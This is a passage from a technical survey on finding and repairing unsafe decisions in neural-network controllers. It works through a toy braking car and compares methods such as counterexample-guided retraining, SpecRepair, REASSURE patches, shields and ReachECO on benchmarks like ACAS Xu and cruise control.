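Most controllers have more than two inputs, so a two-dimensional plot can show only a slice, which varies two inputs and fixes the others. For ACAS Xu, a slice fixes three of the five inputs. The plot is valid only for those fixed values. The toy car shows the same problem in a one-dimensional slice that fixes the gap and varies the speed. At a gap of 15 metres no speed leads to an unsafe decision, but at 18 metres all speeds from about 9.32 to 10 do.

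A projection takes all values of the hidden inputs into account. One common version marks a point if *some* hidden value leads to a failure, and another marks it only if *all* hidden values do. If a picture of the toy car shows the gap and hides the speed, the "some" version marks gaps below 2.4 metres and between 16.94 and 20 metres, or 18% of the axis, while the "all" version marks nothing. Neither is close to the true 1.0%, and readers who don't know which version they are looking at can draw opposite conclusions. Colouring each gap by the share of speeds that fail, which is 6.8% at 18 metres, avoids this problem.

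The "some" version can also mark a point because of a hidden value that never occurs together with it in practice.

Trajectory plots show runs on top of the failure map. Teuber and colleagues made one for a cruise-control network that chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs. They sampled start states from the counterexample regions and found a run in which a bad decision about 5 metres behind the car in front led to a crash. Their plot marks each decision with a dot, because the controller acts only at those points in the run.

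A line without dots to mark the decisions would be misleading. At 10 metres per second, the toy car's safe run from 25 metres and its fatal run from 29 metres both cross the failure region between 20 and 18 metres, but the controller makes a decision there only in the fatal run, at 19 metres. A plot also shows only the runs someone chose to draw, so taking starts from counterexample regions will make crashes look common.

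### Volume and the chance of a failure

Marzari and colleagues note that the violation rate can be read as the probability of an unsafe action. This is correct if every input in the domain is equally likely. In use, however, a machine starts from typical situations and its decisions influence which states come next, so some inputs are more likely than others.

The toy car's failure set fills 1.0% of the domain, but the share of runs that end in an avoidable crash can be much higher or lower:

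| Start states, all equally likely | Runs that end in an avoidable crash |
|---|---|
| Speed 10, gap 20 to 27 | 0% |
| Speed 10, gap 20 to 30 | 20% |
| Any speed and gap in the domain | 38% |

The last figure is so high because runs that start far from the obstacle can still end up in the slow part of the failure set. A car that starts at 2 metres per second or less never brakes, so it rolls through the safe states until it reaches the obstacle. A car that starts above 5 metres per second, up to and including 7, brakes for one second, which slows it to 2 metres per second or less, and then rolls on in the same way.

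In Genin and colleagues' aircraft game, the share of sampled scenarios that reached a critical cube was likewise about twelve times the share of the volume these cubes fill.

The failure set's share of the domain also depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If the toy domain extended to gaps of 300 metres, the failure set would be unchanged but fill only 0.1% of the domain. Rescaling an input, for example by using the logarithm of the gap, also changes this share.

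To estimate the chance of a failure in use, engineers can simulate realistic runs and count how many decisions fall inside the mapped failure set. This count includes unsafe decisions in runs that end without a failure. But if dangerous states are rare in the simulation, the estimate may still be zero. The unsafe Zeppelin controller of Teuber and colleagues, for example, flew 30,000 time steps in random wind without a crash.

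## Retraining on counterexamples

Once developers know where a network decides badly, they can try to correct it by training it further. They usually do this in a loop:

1. Search for inputs on which the network breaks the rule.
2. Label each one with a safe action, or add a penalty to the training loss for breaking the rule there.
3. Train the network, starting from its current weights.
4. Search the new network, and stop if the search finds nothing.

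Control engineers often call this retraining loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. How well it works depends on which counterexamples enter the training data, what labels they get, how much of the old data remains and when the loop stops.

### One round or twenty

Suppose training can change only one number in the toy controller, the weight on the speed unit, which has been 1 so far. With w for this weight, the score is

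score = w × ReLU(v − 2) − ReLU(p − 10).

Each round raises w until the score at the returned state is 0.1, so the car brakes there.

At 10 metres per second, the car should brake at any gap from 10 metres up to 20, but it keeps its speed at gaps of 18 metres or more. If the solver returns the smallest failing gap at this speed each time, it starts with 18 metres. The score there is 8w − 8, so training raises w to 1.0125. The solver then returns 18.1 metres, the new smallest failing gap. Each round raises this gap by 10 centimetres, so the loop needs 20 rounds to reach w = 1.25.

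If the solver returns 19.9 metres first, the score is 8w − 9.9. Training sets w to 1.25, which raises the score to 0.1, and the loop ends after one round.

With w = 1.25, the car keeps its speed only when p is at least 1.25v + 7.5. This line meets the safety limit, v + v²/10, at 10 metres per second and lies above it at lower speeds, so all the high-speed failures are gone. The gap of 19.9 metres was the better training example because the network was further from braking there, with a score of −1.9 compared with 0 at 18 metres.

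No value of w removes the failures at 2 metres per second or less, because the speed unit outputs 0 in those states and w has no effect. Gradient descent can't fix them by adjusting the unit's threshold of 2 either, because a slight change to the threshold leaves the output at 0, except at exactly 2 metres per second. Training would need another adjustable number, such as a constant added to the score. Without one, a loop that also searches the low speeds will never end.

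### Where the labels come from

A counterexample doesn't show which action should replace the wrong one. The toy car has only one other action, so that is the replacement. For a vehicle with continuous steering and throttle, developers can compute a replacement with a slower controller that they trust more.

*Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles* (Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) uses a model predictive controller as this teacher. It trains small networks to steer a simulated car or quadrotor along a given path without straying too far from it. The teacher solves an optimisation problem at every step, which takes a lot of computation, and the networks learn to imitate its answers.

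When a whole run fails, the developers must also decide which of its states need a new label. In the toy car's fatal run from a gap of 29 metres, a teacher that brakes only when necessary disagrees with the network only at 19 metres, so that is the state to relabel. Clavière and colleagues do the same on a larger scale, querying the teacher at the states of each failing run and keeping those where its answer is far enough from the network's.

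Training on these states alone would probably make the network perform worse in states it had handled well. The team therefore kept all earlier data and added a fixed number of examples per round. The car's dataset started with 200 examples and grew by 100 each round, and the quadrotor's started with 100 and grew by 50.

The loop ended when a search of simulated runs found no more failures, or after 25 rounds. It succeeded on 20 of 25 car paths and 24 of 25 quadrotor paths, and only four of these 44 successes took more than five rounds. All five networks that failed on the car had only three or four neurons in their first layer, so they may have been too small to learn the task. The quadrotor's one failure was on by far the most sharply curved path.

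Retraining counts as successful when the search finds no counterexamples, so the result is only as reliable as the search. The team's method combined gradient steps with random restarts. On ten quadrotor networks taken from the training process, it found between 7 and 47 failing runs per network, while 250 random starts found none. A retraining loop that used random search would have accepted all ten. The gradient method can also miss failures. On one car network it found none, while random sampling found two.

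The labels also come without a guarantee. The teacher's optimisation problem favours staying close to the path, but it does not include the limits of the safe zone or any disturbance.

A formal verifier can replace the simulated search. *VESPA* (2026) uses a verifier's counterexamples to fine-tune policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. On CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the mean number of steps that the verifier could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same loop without counterexamples needed ten iterations to get as far as *VESPA* got in two, so extra training alone does not explain the whole gain. On MountainCarContinuous, where a weak car must build momentum to climb out of a valley, the method made an unsafe policy safe in 53 of 60 runs.

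### Penalties that grow

Developers can do without a teacher if the rule itself measures how badly the network breaks it. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, add this measure to the loss. For each counterexample, they define a number f that is negative when the network breaks the rule, and then train on

original loss + Σ μ × max(0, −f).

The original loss preserves the old behaviour, and the weighted sum penalises every remaining violation. Each weight μ starts at 1 and doubles whenever training fails to fix its counterexample.

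In the toy case, let the original loss be the square of the change in the score at 10 metres per second. At the counterexample, a gap of 19.9 metres, the score has to rise by 2, from −1.9 to 0.1. If it rises by d, where d is at most 2, the total loss is d² + μ(2 − d), which is lowest at d = μ/2.

| Penalty weight μ | Rise in score | New score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.4 | Keep speed |
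| 2 | 1 | −0.9 | Keep speed |
| 4 | 2 | 0.1 | Brake |

If the weight on the violation stayed at 1, training would balance the violation against the change in behaviour, and the car would still crash. Repeatedly doubling the weight eventually makes the penalty for the violation larger than the penalty for changing the behaviour.

SpecRepair looks for new counterexamples with a fast optimiser. It calls a verifier only when the optimiser finds none. The verifier either proves that the network satisfies the rule or returns a counterexample for another round.

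Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested it on 36 repair tasks for ACAS Xu, with a limit of three hours each. The original training data was not public, so they sampled inputs uniformly and measured how often the repaired network gave the same advisory as the original. They compared it with three other methods. DL2 also adds the rule to the training loss, nRepair sends inputs that cause violations to a modified copy of the network, and minimal modification uses a solver to calculate new weights.

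| Method | Tasks repaired | Median agreement with original | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | 10,832 |

SpecRepair preserved the old behaviour much better than nRepair but took far longer. These results are less impressive, however, because all 28 of SpecRepair's successes concern rule 2, which the Reluplex team had considered acceptable to break. The tasks also included the violation of rule 8, which that team identified as a real error, but none of the four methods produced a network that provably fixed it.

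### Whether the loop ends

In the toy example, the loop always ends within 20 rounds if it searches only for the high-speed failures. Training on any failure the solver returns, to a score of 0.1, raises w by at least 0.0125, and no high-speed failures remain once w reaches 1.25.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) examines when such a guarantee exists. It treats repair as an optimisation problem in which the weights must satisfy the rule on every permitted input while reducing performance as little as possible. There are infinitely many inputs, and so infinitely many constraints, but each round of the loop uses only the finite number found so far.

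If the loop ends, its result is also a solution of the full problem. Whether it ends depends on the model, the inputs and the counterexamples:

| Model | Inputs | Counterexample returned | Guaranteed to end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Flat-sided, bounded set | Worst violation | Yes |
| Single ReLU neuron | Box | Worst violation | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded set | Worst violation | Unknown |
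| Neural network | Unbounded set | Worst violation | No |
| Any of these | Any | Any violation | No |

The two guarantees also assume a linear rule, for which the worst violation is always at a corner of the input set (for the neuron, the verifier must choose a corner if several points tie). A box has finitely many corners, so the loop can find only finitely many distinct counterexamples. In a larger network, the worst violation can be anywhere in the box and can move each time the weights change.

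Retraining may never finish if the verifier can return any violation, as a very small model shows. The model outputs θ − x, which must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1. Training picks the θ closest to zero that satisfies the rule at every counterexample found so far, without the margin of 0.1 used for the toy car. The correct answer is θ = 1, and a verifier that returns the worst violation, x = 1, leads there in one round. But a verifier may instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. Each of these values is a genuine counterexample, but θ stays below 1/2 however many rounds are run.

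In practice, the team found this less of a problem. They repaired ACAS Xu networks and a handwritten-digit classifier with two versions of the same verifier, one that stopped at the first violation and one that searched for the worst. Searching for the worst violation often meant fewer rounds, but each round took longer, so stopping early was faster in most cases. This qualifies an earlier finding by the SpecRepair team, who had repaired more networks using severe violations. On the digit classifier, a gradient attack found counterexamples about ten times faster than the early-stopping verifier, and some were more severe than the verifier's.

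Boetius and colleagues also used the theory to avoid the loop for linear models. If only the corners matter, training can include all of them as constraints from the start. On 100 linear models from a database index, this method satisfied the stricter of two rules in 72% of cases, compared with 58% for SpecRepair.

### Training a controller with its certificate

Some loops train a controller together with a mathematical certificate of its behaviour. A Lyapunov function V, for example, assigns every state an energy-like value that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the controller reduces V by at least a fixed fraction at every step, the machine is certain to settle at the target. The states from which this is certain form a certified region of attraction.

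The controller and V can both be neural networks. A counterexample is a state in the candidate region where V does not fall fast enough, or from which the next step leaves the searched domain. Training on it can change the controller's action, V, or both.

Successful retraining doesn't always prove that the network itself takes safe actions, because the verifier may check something else. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) trains a policy together with a barrier function, which marks a set of states that the machine can stay inside. The loop adds each counterexample to the samples, restarts training from the last weights and stops after a time limit. But it verifies only the barrier function, not the trained policy, because training a policy that is valid in every state would need far more samples.

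### Training on whole regions

A loop that trains on single points can remove every counterexample it finds and still produce a network that is very hard to verify, because the verifier's bounds over whole boxes may stay loose even when the network behaves well at every point.

Certified training uses the bounds as the training signal. In the toy case, the lowest score in the box with speeds from 9 to 10 and gaps from 17 to 20 is 7w − 10, at v = 9 and p = 20. This bound is −3 when w is 1, and raising w by 0.1 raises it by 0.7. Gradient descent can therefore raise the bound without any counterexample.

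To make the whole box brake, however, w has to exceed 1.43, although 1.25 is enough to remove the failures. The box is too coarse, since it also contains states in which the car can safely keep its speed. Cutting it helps:

- At speeds from 9.5 to 10, the lowest score is 7.5w − 10, which is positive once w exceeds 1.33.
- At speeds from 9 to 9.5 and gaps up to 18.6, the lowest score is 7w − 8.6, which is positive once w exceeds 1.23.
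- At speeds from 9 to 9.5 and gaps above 18.6, keeping speed is always safe.

A weight just above 1.33 now satisfies the rule on all three boxes, and further cuts would bring it closer to 1.25.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to controllers and Lyapunov functions. The training data are boxes covering the whole searched domain. After each pass, the program takes every box in which it cannot yet rule out a violation and halves it along whichever input gives the lowest loss. For the quadrotor, the data grew from about 46,000 boxes to 29 million. The loss also includes the worst violation that a gradient attack finds in each box, which helps remove most real failures early on.

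When training ended, between 94% and almost 100% of the boxes needed no further cuts, depending on the machine. α,β-CROWN then verified the rest by cutting them further. It can start from the training boxes instead of the whole domain.

The table compares the resulting controllers with earlier ones from a CEGIS loop. The times cover only the final verification, which for certified training reuses the training boxes. The certified share is the volume of the region of attraction divided by the volume of the searched box.

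| Machine | State variables | Time, CEGIS | Time, certified training | Certified share, CEGIS | Certified share, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Path-following vehicle, large steering range | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 50.8% | 57.8% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 0.06% | 1.0% |
| Same, with estimated state | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 0.0007% | 0.1% |

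Part of the speed comes from reusing the boxes. Without them, verifying the quadrotor in the third row takes 144 seconds, and the one in the last row isn't finished after 12 hours. That last region is 164 times larger than the one from the CEGIS loop, but it still covers only about a thousandth of the searched box. (Some of the remaining states may be impossible to stabilise with any controller.)

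Training often takes longer than with CEGIS, up to two hours for these systems. Shi and colleagues report the lowest total time on the largest system, the quadrotor with an estimated state. They have tested only systems with up to eight state variables, and say that too many state variables may make verification impossible.

In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues also recommend certified training over loops that train on single points, and say that CEGIS typically needs a specially designed starting point. They report a smaller speedup for the quadrotor, with verification five times faster after certified training than after CEGIS. The two papers share two authors, so support for the method so far comes largely from its developers.

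### What retraining can break

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) criticize retraining because it can cause new failures far from the counterexamples. Shi and his co-authors note that this can happen during certified training too, when further updates bring a counterexample back into a box that had already passed. Proofs about the old network also don't apply to the retrained one.

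Even a successful repair can make the machine less useful. Raising the toy weight from 1 to 1.25 makes the car brake in an additional area of 8, out of the domain's 300. The failures take up only 1.04 of that area, so the car now brakes unnecessarily in the rest. Similarly, using SpecRepair to make the digit classifier robust around one image lowered its accuracy from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%, and doing so for ten images at once lowered it to 93.1%.

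The loss grows if the rule is too strict. An engineer who assumes that the toy car brakes at only 2.5 m/s² would have to raise the weight to 2.5. This would increase the additional braking area from 8 to 48 without preventing any more crashes.

A network can also satisfy a rule in a way its designers didn't intend. A controller that always brakes never makes an unsafe decision in the toy domain, but it also makes no progress. Lyapunov training can shrink the certified region until it contains almost no states, which makes the rule trivially true. Shi and colleagues therefore penalise regions that are too small.

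Training can fix every failure the search covers and still leave most accidents in place. If the toy loop searches only speeds from 8 to 10 metres per second, the failures at low speed remain. With all start states equally likely, the share of runs that end in an avoidable crash drops only from 38.2% to 37.5%. Rules about single decisions can also miss accidents, because small errors can build up over a long run, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026).

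Retraining can also hide a network's failures from the search method instead of removing them. SoundnessBench used this effect on purpose, and a retraining loop that relies on a single attack might produce it by accident. The final search should therefore use a sound and complete verifier, or at least a method that was not used in training.

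## Editing the network or changing its design

Retraining can alter every weight in a network, and nobody can predict which other decisions will change. An engineer who already has a list or map of the failures can instead calculate a change to a few weights, add a patch that acts only near the failures, or let a second controller take over there. Some failures come from the network's design, and a different design may prevent them.

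### Changing one number

The toy controller fails in 1.0% of its domain. Changing the constant in the speed unit from −2 to 0 removes all these failures. The score becomes ReLU(v) − ReLU(p − 10), so a moving car keeps its speed only if p is at least v + 10. For speeds up to 10 metres per second, v + 10 is never below the safety limit of v + v²/10.

But the car now brakes in many states where it could safely have kept its speed. The edit alters 12.7% of all decisions to correct 1.0%. It also leaves no margin at v = 10 and p = 20. The score there is 10 − 10 = 0, so the car keeps its speed for a second. It then stops with a gap of exactly zero, and would crash if its brakes were 1% weaker.

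Raising the output weight of the speed unit from 1 to 1.25, as in the previous section, changes just 2.7% of decisions, but it removes only the high-speed failures.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to how many decisions it alters. Adding 0.1 to the score removes the low-speed failures and alters 7.0% of decisions, more than twice as many as adding 0.25 to the output weight. The original score is exactly 0 wherever both units are off, so adding even a tiny positive constant makes the car brake throughout that region.

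### The smallest change to the weights

A verifier holds the weights fixed and searches for a failing input. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) instead starts with a fixed set of failing inputs and uses a solver to find the smallest change to the output layer that corrects the network on them.

At v = 10 and p = 19.9, the toy car's two units output 8 and 9.9. Their output weights, w and u, are both originally 1, and the score is 8w − 9.9u. To raise the score to 0.1, the solver can increase w by 0.25 or decrease u by about 0.20. If it minimises the total change, it will decrease u.

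This guarantees the right output on the listed inputs, but not on any others. It can also be very slow. Sotoudeh and Thakur, whose faster method comes next, report that it repaired only three points of an ACAS Xu network after a few days.

Repairing a network's response to some inputs can severely damage its accuracy on others. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) examined repaired versions of a handwritten-digit classifier that Goldberger and colleagues had published. The repairs were meant to remove watermarks, images that an owner trains a network to label in a chosen way as proof of ownership. Removing one watermark lowered the accuracy from 96.8% to 87.5%, and removing 25 lowered it to 6.7%, which is worse than guessing.

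A follow-up, *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), extends the approach from one layer to several.

### Repairing points and polytopes with linear programming

Weights in earlier layers are harder to change because they have two roles. In the toy car, the constant −2 determines both how much the speed unit outputs and the speed at which it switches on. A small edit can therefore move a state into a different activation pattern, so the score does not depend linearly on the edit.

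*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses two copies of the network. The first keeps its original weights and only determines which ReLUs are on. The second uses this on-off pattern to calculate the output, and the repair changes only this second copy. For any given input, the output then depends linearly on changes to any one layer. Linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can therefore find the smallest repair to that layer or prove that none exists.

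If an engineer changes −2 to 0 in the second copy of the toy network, the speed unit outputs v above 2 metres per second and stays off at lower speeds. This removes the high-speed failures and alters 5.3% of decisions. It also makes the unit's output jump from 0 to 2 at 2 metres per second, and Fu and Li criticise the method for such discontinuities. No change to the first layer can fix the low-speed failures, because both units are off there, so the repair has to add a constant to the output layer.

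The same method can repair infinitely many inputs at once. If a polytope has a single activation pattern, the score is linear inside it, so its lowest value is at a corner. The triangle that encloses the toy car's high-speed failures has corners at roughly (8.89, 16.89), (10, 18) and (10, 20), where the first coordinate is speed. If only the output weight w may change and every score has to be at least 0.1, the third corner requires 8w − 10 ≥ 0.1, so w must be at least 1.2625. This also satisfies the condition at the other two corners, so it corrects the whole triangle.

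Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this on the ACAS Xu network that breaks rule 8. They had to make two compromises:

- Their program for dividing the input space handles only two dimensions on a network of this size, but the rule covers five. They therefore repaired ten two-dimensional slices that contained violations.
- The rule permits either of two advisories, and a linear program can't express this "or". They required whichever of the two the original network had scored higher.

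The linear program found a repair in the last layer and proved that the other layers had none. The repaired network provably obeys rule 8 everywhere on the ten slices. The table compares this repair with fine-tuning, which is further training on sampled points, here applied to all the weights.

| | Linear program | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Other counterexamples still wrong (of 5,466) | 290 | 216 |
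| Correct decisions that became wrong (of 5,466) | 0 | 650 |
| Time | 21 seconds | Stopped after 78 minutes |

The linear program caused no new errors in this sample, but the 290 remaining counterexamples show that the network still breaks rule 8 outside the repaired slices.

### Local patches

A weight edit can alter decisions far from the failure. REASSURE, the method of Fu and Li, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network to the output:

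1. Find the region around the failing input in which the network is linear.
2. Use linear programming to calculate a linear correction that satisfies the rule throughout this region, with its largest value as small as possible.
3. Build a support function from ReLUs that is 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it.
4. Combine the two so that the correction applies in full inside the region and vanishes outside.

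In the toy car's high-speed triangle, the score is v − p + 8. Adding the correction p − v − 7.9 gives a score of 0.1 everywhere in the triangle, so the car brakes.

For each side of the region, the support function contains the term

ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz),

where z is positive inside that side and negative outside it. With γ = 10, the term is 1 on the inside, 0.5 at z = −0.05, and 0 from z = −0.1 outwards. This narrow border prevents a jump in the output, and a larger γ makes it narrower.

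Fu and Li prove that their method always finds a patch and that linear regions which don't touch the patched one keep exactly the same output. If γ is large enough, a neighbouring region that obeyed the rule before the patch still obeys it afterwards, though its output may change in ways the rule doesn't cover.

REASSURE and the linear program were both tested on a small collision-avoidance network that gives horizontal advice. In 87 linear regions, the network broke a rule about intruders approaching from the left, similar to ACAS Xu rule 5. Both methods repaired all 87 regions. Accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9% to 97.8% with REASSURE and to 85.6% with the linear program. REASSURE took 2.5 seconds and the linear program took 26.

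The team also checked 79 regions in which the network obeyed the mirror-image rule for intruders approaching from the right. The linear program broke 8% of these when it repaired 20 or 50 regions, and REASSURE broke none.

However, each patch needed about 66 new parameters, so repairing 87 regions added about 5,700 to a network that originally had 3,000. At the same rate, patching all 49,428 counterexample regions of the VerticalCAS "descend" network would add more than 3 million.

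### A fallback controller

An engineer can also leave the network as it is and check the state before each action. If the state lies in the mapped failure set, a simpler fallback controller chooses the action. Teuber and colleagues suggest using their maps of unsafe regions this way.

For the toy car, the fallback controller always brakes. Using it on the exact failure set changes 1.0% of decisions, the minimum needed to remove every failure. If all start states are equally likely, the share of runs that end in an avoidable crash drops from 38% to zero. With an output weight of 1.25 instead, the share is 37.5%.

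| Change to the toy controller | Decisions altered | High-speed failures | Low-speed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant in the speed unit from −2 to 0 | 12.7% | Removed | Removed |
| The same change in the second copy only | 5.3% | Removed | Remain |
| Output weight from 1 to 1.25 | 2.7% | Removed | Remain |
| 0.1 added to the score | 7.0% | Mostly remain | Removed |
| Brake in every 1 × 1 cell that contains a failure | 3.0% | Removed | Removed |
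| Patch or fallback on two triangles that enclose the failures | 1.2% | Removed | Removed |
| Patch or fallback on the exact failure set | 1.0% | Removed | Removed |

The fallback controller should not take over throughout a counterexample region, because most states there are safe. Braking everywhere in the toy car's two regions would alter 49% of decisions.

The guarantee requires a complete map, a fallback action that is safe everywhere on it, and accurate sensors. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 19.95 metres from the obstacle, but its sensor reads 20.05, the fallback controller stays off and the car crashes. An engineer therefore has to extend the map by at least the largest possible sensor error.

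Some fallback systems do not need a map. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) write a simple program that imitates the network and prove that the program never leaves a set of safe states. While the machine runs, a monitor predicts the next state for each action the network proposes. If that state is outside the set, the program's action replaces the network's. Engineers call such a system a shield.

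For a pendulum that has to stay upright, the program is a single formula, −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity. The original safety rule lets the pendulum lean up to 90 degrees, and in simulation the program never had to override the network. If a new use allows only 30 degrees, engineers can write and verify a new program without retraining the network. On the machines Zhu and colleagues tested, the shield typically added a few percent to the running time.

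The guarantee holds for any network but depends on the model that predicts the next state. If the proven set is much smaller than the set of recoverable states, the shield may also override safe actions.

Kresse and colleagues point to a 2024 method that combines the two ideas by using verification in advance to find the regions where a shield has to be active.

### Repairing a failed closed-loop proof

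The network edits and patches above need a rule that identifies the wrong decisions. A failed closed-loop check may show only that a crash is possible, and the mistake may have come several steps before the crash. Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, works backwards from the failure to find a decision that can still prevent it.

The method requires a controller that divides the state space into cells and assigns one action to each. The team used differentiable weightless controllers, which use small lookup tables instead of weighted sums. They can be trained by gradient descent, and a program can then convert them exactly into a digital circuit.

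ReachECO first encloses all possible runs step by step, as in other reachable-set analyses. Suppose it knows only that a negative gap is a crash, and the forward check includes the toy car's run from 29 metres at 10 metres per second. The check fails when the car is 1.5 metres from the obstacle and moving at 5 metres per second. The backward search then goes as follows:

1. From 1.5 metres at 5 metres per second, both braking and keeping speed lead to a crash. The state is in the losing set.
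2. One second earlier, the car was at 9 metres and 10 metres per second. Both actions still lead to a crash, so this state is in the losing set too.
3. A second before that, the car was at 19 metres and 10 metres per second. Braking now leaves it at 11.5 metres and 5 metres per second, from where it can stop. The repair has to make the car brake here.

The real search uses boxes of states instead of single states. An action counts as safe only if every box that could follow it also has a safe action, and so on up to the step where the check failed.

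Each search produces a constraint that lists all the safe continuations it found. Another solver then chooses one action for each cell to satisfy all the constraints, and tries to stay close to the original controller. If two failures need different actions in the same cell, ReachECO looks further back for an earlier decision that resolves the conflict. After each repair, it resumes the forward check from the first step the change could affect, because new actions can lead to new states.

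The final patch is a small addition to the circuit. It uses comparisons that the controller already makes to identify the repaired cells, looks up a correction and adds it to the whole-number output. The correction is zero in all other cells. The patch therefore has no border like REASSURE's and no rounding error.

Kresse and colleagues prove three guarantees:

- If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, no run from the start range reaches an unsafe state within the time limit. If the set of reachable states stops growing, this holds for runs of any length.
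- The procedure always ends, either with a repair or with "unknown".
- If a repair exists for the given cells and actions, and the method's own enclosures are tight enough to certify it, ReachECO finds one. This requires a search through every action and a joint solver that never times out.

The team calls such an exhaustive search "largely aspirational", and its experiments tried only a limited set of actions. ReachECO also doesn't guarantee the smallest repair, because finding one is NP-complete even for simpler problems.

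### Results for cruise control, docking and steering

In the cruise-control test, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. The start range covered about 96% of the states with gaps up to 100 metres in which the car was closing in but could still avoid a crash. (The simulated car can brake at 100 m/s², far harder than a real one.)

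ReachECO certified all five controllers for runs of any length, and none crashed in simulation afterwards. The table compares ReachECO with fine-tuning and REASSURE. The mean change is the change in actions, which are on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Controller type | Losing set given | Certified | Time (seconds) | States with a changed action | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Cells | Yes | Yes | 2 | 8.2% | 0.036 |
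| Fine-tuning | Cells | Yes | Yes | 25 | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning | ReLU | Yes | Yes | 1,760 | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE | ReLU | Yes | No | 88, repair only | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO | Cells | No | Yes | 19 | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| Fine-tuning with a safety reward | ReLU | No | No | 47 | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both methods repaired the same kind of controller. ReachECO was about twelve times faster and changed far fewer actions. Fine-tuning the ReLU controller changed the action in many more states than ReachECO did, but the mean change was the same.

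REASSURE made the smallest change, but it was applied to a single ReLU network, which had crashed in only 12.7% of runs before the repair. The verifier could not process the patched network, so nobody knows whether the repair made it safe. None of the five attempts at fine-tuning with a safety reward removed all crashes.

Knowing the losing set makes the search much faster. With start gaps of up to 30 metres, ReachECO took an average of 163 seconds without collecting information about the losing set, 29 seconds when it recorded losing states as it found them, and 3 seconds with the exact set.

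A controller can pass many simulations and still fail certification, as the Car2D steering test shows. In this test, a car has to avoid two obstacles on its way to a goal, and the original controller did so in all 1,000 random runs. By the 3/N rule, this limits the failure rate to about 0.3% for start states drawn the same way. But the reachable-set analysis found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells and certified the repaired controller in 42 seconds.

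The sampled runs almost never entered some of these cells. The experiment does not show whether the repair removed rare failures that the simulations missed, or whether it changed safe decisions because the enclosure was too wide.

No tool in the 2025 comparison had certified spacecraft docking for the full start range. ReachECO certified three new controllers, though not the benchmark's own, for a start range larger than the benchmark's, with proofs that cover the whole approach until docking. One controller needed no changes, another needed changes to 5 cells, and the third needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of its total.

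All three tasks have at most four state variables. The backward search takes a lot of computation when a mistake comes many steps before the crash, and the program needs motion bounds written for each machine. ReachECO also can't repair an ordinary ReLU network, so engineers have to choose a cell-based controller before training.

### Choosing a different design

In the docking experiment, cell-based controllers performed almost as well before repair as the benchmark's smooth neural network, earning average rewards of 2.99 to 3.07 compared with its 3.10. In cruise control, however, four of the five cell-based controllers crashed more often than the ReLU network before repair.

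Cells become less practical as the number of inputs grows. With ten divisions per input, four inputs require 10,000 cells and ten inputs require 10 billion. Kresse and colleagues mention controllers that use a linear formula in each cell instead of a constant action, which allows larger cells.

A failure may also show that a network needs another unit. The toy car fails at low speeds because both units are off and the score is flat. Adding ReLU(1.2v − p) to the score makes the car brake whenever the gap is below 1.2v. This fixes every low-speed failure and alters only 0.8% of decisions. Combining the new unit with an output weight of 1.25 removes all failures and alters 3.5% of decisions.

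REASSURE's results support adding units after training, since its patches consist of extra ReLUs. They don't show that a network given extra units before training would learn to use them in the right places.

Designers can also train a separate network for each mode of operation, as in ACAS Xu. Fu and Li repaired one network from such a set without changing the others. Separate networks can also be smaller and therefore easier to verify. Their safety benefit is plausible, but this experiment didn't test it against a single large network. Using separate networks also complicates closed-loop analysis, which has to track every switch between them.

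The choice of activation function determines which methods are available. REASSURE needs ReLUs. Sotoudeh and Thakur's polytope repair needs piecewise linear activations, but their point repair also works with smooth functions such as tanh. In Teuber and colleagues' framework, the safety question is decidable for ReLUs and other piecewise polynomial functions, so an algorithm can always settle it in principle. They do not list it as decidable for the wider class that includes the smooth sigmoid function.

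The advice to make a network smaller is less reliable, because most tools failed on the small drone benchmark and a network can also be too small to learn its task. Engineers can run a small trial with the verifier they plan to use before settling on a design. The trial should include a repaired network, because a patch can make a network the verifier accepts into one it can't process.
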